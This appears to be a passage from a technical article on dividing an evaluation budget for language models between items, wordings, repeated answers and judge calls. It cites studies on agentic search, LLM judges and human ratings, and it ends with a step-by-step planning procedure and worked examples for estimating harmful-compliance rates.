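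The halving probably depends on measuring the error against accuracy on that pool of questions. If an evaluation includes every question in the pool, the choice of questions adds no error, and most of the remaining error comes from wording. For a claim that extends to similar questions outside the pool, wording made up under 3% of the variance in Messing's main MMLU analysis, so averaging over wordings could have reduced the error by only 1% or 2%.

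### Questions, searches and answers

Tests of AI agents have a further level between the item and the answer, because the agent can take a different route each time. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared two search methods for agents that search the web and answer a question from the documents they find. One method plans four queries in advance, and the other adapts later queries to earlier results. A budget for this comparison can go to more questions, more searches per question (trajectories), or more answers from the same documents (reads). They ran three designs that each used about 34 million tokens.

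| Questions | Trajectories per question | Reads per trajectory | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The questions came from existing datasets and cost nothing to write, so the rule for K predicts this order. A pilot on 96 other questions also predicted all three standard errors to within 4%. A cruder forecast, which assumed only that the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, was equally accurate.

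Designs that used the same number of tokens did not cost the same. Providers discount text they have recently processed, so reading the same documents five times costs much less than five times the price of one read. After multiplying each design's variance by its recorded fees, Ning and colleagues could not tell whether more questions or more reads gave better value. The ratio between the two was 1.01, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.40. More questions still gave better value than more trajectories when searches cost up to $1 per thousand. A team should therefore take its prices from the pilot's actual bill.

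The study also shows that the inputs to an allocation formula can be unreliable. With two trajectories per question, differences between questions appeared to account for 70% of the variance of a single result, and differences between trajectories for 17%. With five trajectories on the same 48 questions, the shares were 32% and 55%. This usually had little effect on the design. Across 15 combinations of model, question set and method of selecting documents, using one read instead of the estimated best number raised the variance by at most 9.9%, though the uncertainty for the larger of the two models extended up to 57%.

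### Giving some items more answers than others

So far every item has received the same number of answers. If a model always refuses one request and only sometimes refuses another, extra answers to the first are wasted. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) built a method that makes more judge calls on the answers whose scores vary most. They tested it by resampling from 30 stored ratings of each of 1,000 answers, with two judges and four qualities such as helpfulness. After 50,000 calls, the method's largest error on any answer was close to that of even allocation after 100,000. It was slightly smaller in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, and slightly larger in the rest.

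The method must first estimate the variances, so it allocated its first 20,164 calls evenly. When a different setting shortened this phase to 10,807 calls, the method lost nearly all of its advantage by the 50,000th call, presumably because it had badly underestimated some variances.

Saha and colleagues minimise the worst error on any single answer, which suits someone who needs a reliable score for each one. This requires making the number of answers to each item proportional to the variance of its answers. The variance of an average rate is smallest when the number is instead proportional to their standard deviation, a rule called Neyman allocation. Neither rule would improve the team's average rate much. Answer sampling contributes 13% of the variance for a claim about this model on similar items and under 4% for a claim about the recipe, so even a perfect allocation could remove no more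 than that.

Uneven allocation is more useful when the claim covers only the 200 items. If half of them always got the same label, moving all the answers to the other half would lower the standard error from 0.83 points to 0.59. The team would have to average within each item before averaging over items, or the items with more answers would count more than the others. It would also need to know which items never vary, and five answers with the same label are weak evidence of that.

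### Why human ratings can need many repeats

Studies of human raters disagree about how to split a budget between items and ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for the same total number of ratings, as many as 100 per item could be better than fewer. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) fitted simulations to five datasets, including one in which 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to reliably separate two models on at least one measure. The smallest sufficient budget almost always used more than 10 ratings per item.

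Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. An average score needs only one rating per item, because errors on different items cancel. Pandita and colleagues used some measures that compare the whole spread of opinion on an item with the spread a model predicts. These measures benefit most from more ratings, because one rating isn't enough to estimate spread. A safety team therefore needs many raters per answer to find out whether people disagree about it, but only one to estimate the average harm rate from the same data.

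### Why Messing and Wang disagree about repeats

Messing found repeated answers nearly worthless, while Wang recommends them for most controlled experiments. The formula for K shows why their advice conflicts only when taken out of context.

Messing estimates a single score. Differences between items contribute fully to the variance of that estimate, so the ratio of answer variance to between-item variance is small, at 0.76 in the running example. Wang estimates the difference between two models on the same questions. Pairing removes most of the variation between items but leaves the answer noise of both models, which raises the ratio in the example to 0.1374/0.03, or 4.6. If each item uses 20 units of the budget and both models answer every item, the best K is √(20/2 × 4.6), or about 7, compared with 4 for the single score. For Wang's two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the standard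 error from answers was six times the one from items, so the ratio is 36 and the best K is 19 with the same budget units per item and answer.

The supply of items matters at least as much. If new items were free and unlimited, the best K would be 1 even for Wang's comparisons, because each new item helps average out both kinds of noise. But tests such as SWE-bench Verified and HumanEval have a fixed set of tasks, and a developer who has used them all can only repeat them. Messing's plans started with most of the 200 MMLU questions unused, so each repeat replaced a new question. When the questions ran out, he could still add new wordings, each of which also produces a new answer.

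A repeat in Messing's safety data is another judge call on the same text, so it can't reduce the randomness of the tested model's answers, whereas in Wang's work the model answers again. In the SWE-bench example, the two runs differed by only 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5, about what the formula predicts for five answers per task. The result still applies only to those two runs, not to the recipes behind them.

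Wang also warns that with enough repeats even a tiny, consistent difference becomes statistically significant, so an evaluator who runs many repeats needs a separate standard for how large a difference must be to matter.

### A planning procedure

A team can put these calculations together in the following order.

1. Write down the claim, including what it generalises over.
2. Name the decision and the smallest difference that would change it. For a single rate, this sets how wide the interval can be. For a comparison, it sets the minimum detectable effect or the margin.
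3. List the prices of a training run, an item, a wording and a graded answer, along with any limits on supply. Staff time for writing and checking requests often costs more than the computing.
4. Take the variance components from a pilot or a similar experiment, using cautious values for any factor with only a few levels.
5. Calculate the floor, which is the standard error that would remain with unlimited items and answers. For a claim about a recipe, it is √(seed/S + wording/V), where S and V are the largest numbers of models and wordings the team can afford. If the floor is too high for step 2, no purchase of items or answers will help.
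6. Rotate wordings over the items, and judges too if the claim covers more than one, since this adds few or no calls. Then use the two square-root rules to get starting values for answers per item and answers per model.
7. Put those values and their neighbours into the full variance formula and pick the cheapest design that meets step 2. Check it by simulating the planned analysis, with the cautious components and a realistic share of unusable answers.
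8. Before the main run, record the numbers of models, wordings, items and answers, the judge and its instructions, the rules for excluding data, the clustering, the main comparison and any planned early looks. Otherwise the team could add seeds or wordings until it liked the result.

Suppose the team wants to estimate harmful compliance to within ±3 points. For a claim about the recipe, ten models, ten wordings and 670 items would be enough, with each item given once to each model and once in each wording. This design would use about 40,000 units. For a claim about one existing model, 452 items, each in five of the ten wordings, would be enough and would use about 11,300 units. If the team is deciding whether to release that model, it needs only the second claim, so the extra 28,700 units would be unnecessary.

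Narrowing the claim is a mistake when the decision depends on the wider one. A team that can train only one model per recipe may report that the two models differ, but that gives others little reason to adopt one recipe over the other. The team also has to state the narrower claim wherever it reports the result, including in the title and summary, because readers will otherwise assume the wider one.

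Sometimes the budget is too small for the experiment to be worth running. With 15,000 units, the best design for comparing two recipes uses about three models per recipe and 115 items, and its minimum detectable effect is 9.5 points. If the true difference is 5 points, the team has about a 32% chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 43,000 units, with eight models per recipe, and somewhat more after allowing for having to estimate the seed variance. A team that can't spend that much could pool its money with another group, or run a small study and publish it as a pilot, with the variance components as its main result. If neither is possible and the decision would be the same whatever the test found, the money is better spent elsewhere.
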